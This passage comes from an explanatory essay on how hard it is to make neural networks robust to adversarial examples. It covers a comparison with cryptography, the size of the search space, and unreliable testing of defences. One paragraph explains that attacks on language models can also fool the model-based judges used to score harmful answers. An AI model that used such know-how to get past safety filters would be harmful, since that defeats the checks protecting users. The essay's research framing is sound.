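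A method that made networks reliably robust would plausibly meet the criterion, especially if it also worked beyond image classifiers. An explanation that did not provide such a method might not, unless it changed how researchers understand learning in general. The comparison is therefore a reasonable judgement of how much a solution would be worth, but it does not indicate how long one will take to find.

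### The comparison with cryptography

In his 2022 slides, Carlini wrote that cryptographers had needed less than six years to arrive at AES, the standard symmetric-key cipher, which he called "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, he wrote, machine learning researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

In the interview, Carlini said that cryptographers design ciphers like AES by proposing one that scrambles data in many layers, letting others attack it, and changing whatever failed. The designers of AES could show only that certain known types of attack will not work, and nobody has proved it secure against every possible attack, but leading cryptographers have since failed to break it. Carlini thinks networks might become robust in the same way, without anyone understanding why, although he would prefer a defence that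 people could explain.

Cryptography and adversarial machine learning have very different standards of success. One version of AES has a 128-bit key, so an attacker who tries every key needs up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. Carlini said cryptographers would consider it broken if someone found a method that needed 2¹²⁷, even though that is still far more than any computer could perform. The best CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, get about a quarter of the test images wrong under attack.

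Cryptographers also have an easier task because a cipher only has to resist attack. They can choose any scrambling function that the key can reverse, and can add more layers to the cipher, although this makes it somewhat slower. A classifier must first be useful, which means agreeing with people about which pictures show cats, and nobody can write down a function that does this.

Carlini's dates also exaggerate the contrast. In the interview, he said people had spent about 30 years breaking ciphers and learning from the results. The six years in his slides evidently leave out much of that work. Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began in 2013, so compared with those 30 years, the field is not yet slow.

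### What makes the problem hard

A robust classifier has to label an image correctly under every allowed change, and at a budget of 8/255 a CIFAR-10 image can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible changes. Fort points out that the harmful changes can be so rare that random sampling would almost never find one, even though there are enough of them for a deliberate search to find them easily. Ordinary tests on randomly chosen images therefore reveal almost nothing about these harmful changes.

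Even a respectable robust accuracy gives little security against repeated attacks. Carlini said that an attacker who tries four times against a network with 70% robust accuracy will probably succeed once. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A network would need a robust accuracy of 99.93% to have an even chance of withstanding 1,000 such attempts.

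Another obstacle is that researchers have no theory of what a network will learn from a given dataset, design and training method. Windows on Theory's *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019) points out that people often say they don't understand deep learning without specifying what they don't understand. The UK's AI Security Institute still lists a theory of training as an open research problem and argues that, without one, developers are building advanced AI by trial and error. For adversarial examples, this means nobody can predict before training which fragile patterns a network will use.

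Examining a trained network helps only partly. In the interview, Carlini said that sparse autoencoders find some features that people can name and others that people cannot. The unnamed ones may be the non-robust features that an attacker exploits.

Researchers also have no agreed test of an explanation. In his lecture, Shamir went further than most by making a numerical prediction. According to a newer version of his model, the average L2 distance from an image to an adversarial example should be about 1, whatever the dataset or the type of network. He reported these measurements:

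| Dataset | Average distance between two images | Average distance to an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 9 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | 132 | 1.11 |

The distance between images grows almost fifteenfold from MNIST to ImageNet, while the distance to an adversarial example varies by a factor of only about 2.4. This regularity is striking, but the exact distance depends on the network and the attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked misclassified almost every image at a budget of 0.25, about a third of Shamir's average. Adversarial training also increases the distance. The prediction would favour Shamir's model only if it differed from those of rival explanations, and most of them do not predict a distance. Shamir said that his model also explains the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which they regard as evidence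 for their own account.

Unreliable evaluation slows the search for a remedy. In his 2024 talk, Carlini said testing a defence should be easy, because the gradient descent that trains a network can also attack it. Ordinary software has no equivalent, and people often have to find its bugs one at a time. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked. But many researchers have tested their own defences badly, and others have then built on reported gains that did not exist.

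Rando and colleagues think evaluation is even harder for language models. No formula defines a harmful answer, and gradients are less useful for text because words cannot change by tiny amounts. People still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but an attack may fool that model too. A defence that filters its answers with the same judge would get a perfect score even if harmful answers got through. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

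### The case for a lower rating

The problem may seem so hard partly because researchers have defined it badly. In a summary of his own talk, David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that the usual definitions of adversarial examples are probably wrong and may be misleading researchers. Carlini conceded in 2024 that his field might have picked too hard a problem, since it lets the attacker know everything about the network and change any pixel.

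Others have found the standard problem too narrow. AIhub's *unsolved ml safety problems* (2021), an article about a research roadmap, recommends studying attacks that people can see and attacks whose type is not known in advance. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image whose correct class was unambiguous. This made defense harder, but defenders only had to avoid confident mistakes, since their classifier could decline to answer when it was unsure.

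Perfect robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size may be the wrong target, because some allowed changes alter what people see. A better definition of robustness would change that target, but it would not remove the vulnerability. Ordinary networks also fail when each pixel value changes by one or two levels out of 255, and for most images a change that small leaves the right answer clear.

Networks may also be vulnerable for several reasons. Some attacks exploit quirks of one network, others exploit patterns that its retrained copies share, and superposition alone can make a toy network vulnerable. If there are several causes, researchers may already have much of the explanation. They would still need to measure carefully how much each cause contributes, but that might not require a breakthrough. Fixing the vulnerability would still be difficult, because an attacker needs only one weakness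 that the defender has missed.

Larger networks and more training might also solve the problem. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, presents adversarial training as a possible way to make image classifiers robust without abandoning neural networks. Carlini answered in 2024 that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen steadily until 2020, on a trend that suggested about 90% by 2024, but had since levelled off. Progress did slow sharply, though "levelled off" is slightly too strong, since the record rose by about eight percentage points in those four years.

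Greater capability does not seem to bring robustness automatically. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to attack despite playing better than any human, although safety researchers often assumed that capability would bring robustness. These systems are good at only one narrow task, so they are weaker evidence about general systems. Rando and colleagues acknowledge a common view that newer language models are harder to attack, but reply that typical attacks may have become less successful while the worst case has barely improved.

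Some researchers think society can manage without robust networks. Carlini compares this to a company that has a second person review every code change because anyone can make a mistake. Similarly, the software around an AI agent could stop it from typing into a password field, whatever the model's output. Such limits make attacks less damaging but leave the network just as easy to fool. Rando and colleagues warn that complicated, secret layers of protection prevent outsiders from testing whether a system is secure.

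### Whether AI research systems change the estimate

It is unclear whether any AI research system of 2026 has contributed to this question, and no widely known explanation or lasting defence has come from one. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Carlini, described AI's role in developing adversarial attacks as still quite limited at the time. AI systems have since become much better at programming, mathematics and running experiments, so a difficulty rating based on human effort, such as 9,000 papers in ten years, is now a poor guide to how long the problem will take. AI systems could probably save the most time on tasks with a clear score, such as attacking a proposed defence or searching for better training methods, although large training runs would still be expensive. They may help less in choosing between explanations until researchers agree on which results would count against each one.
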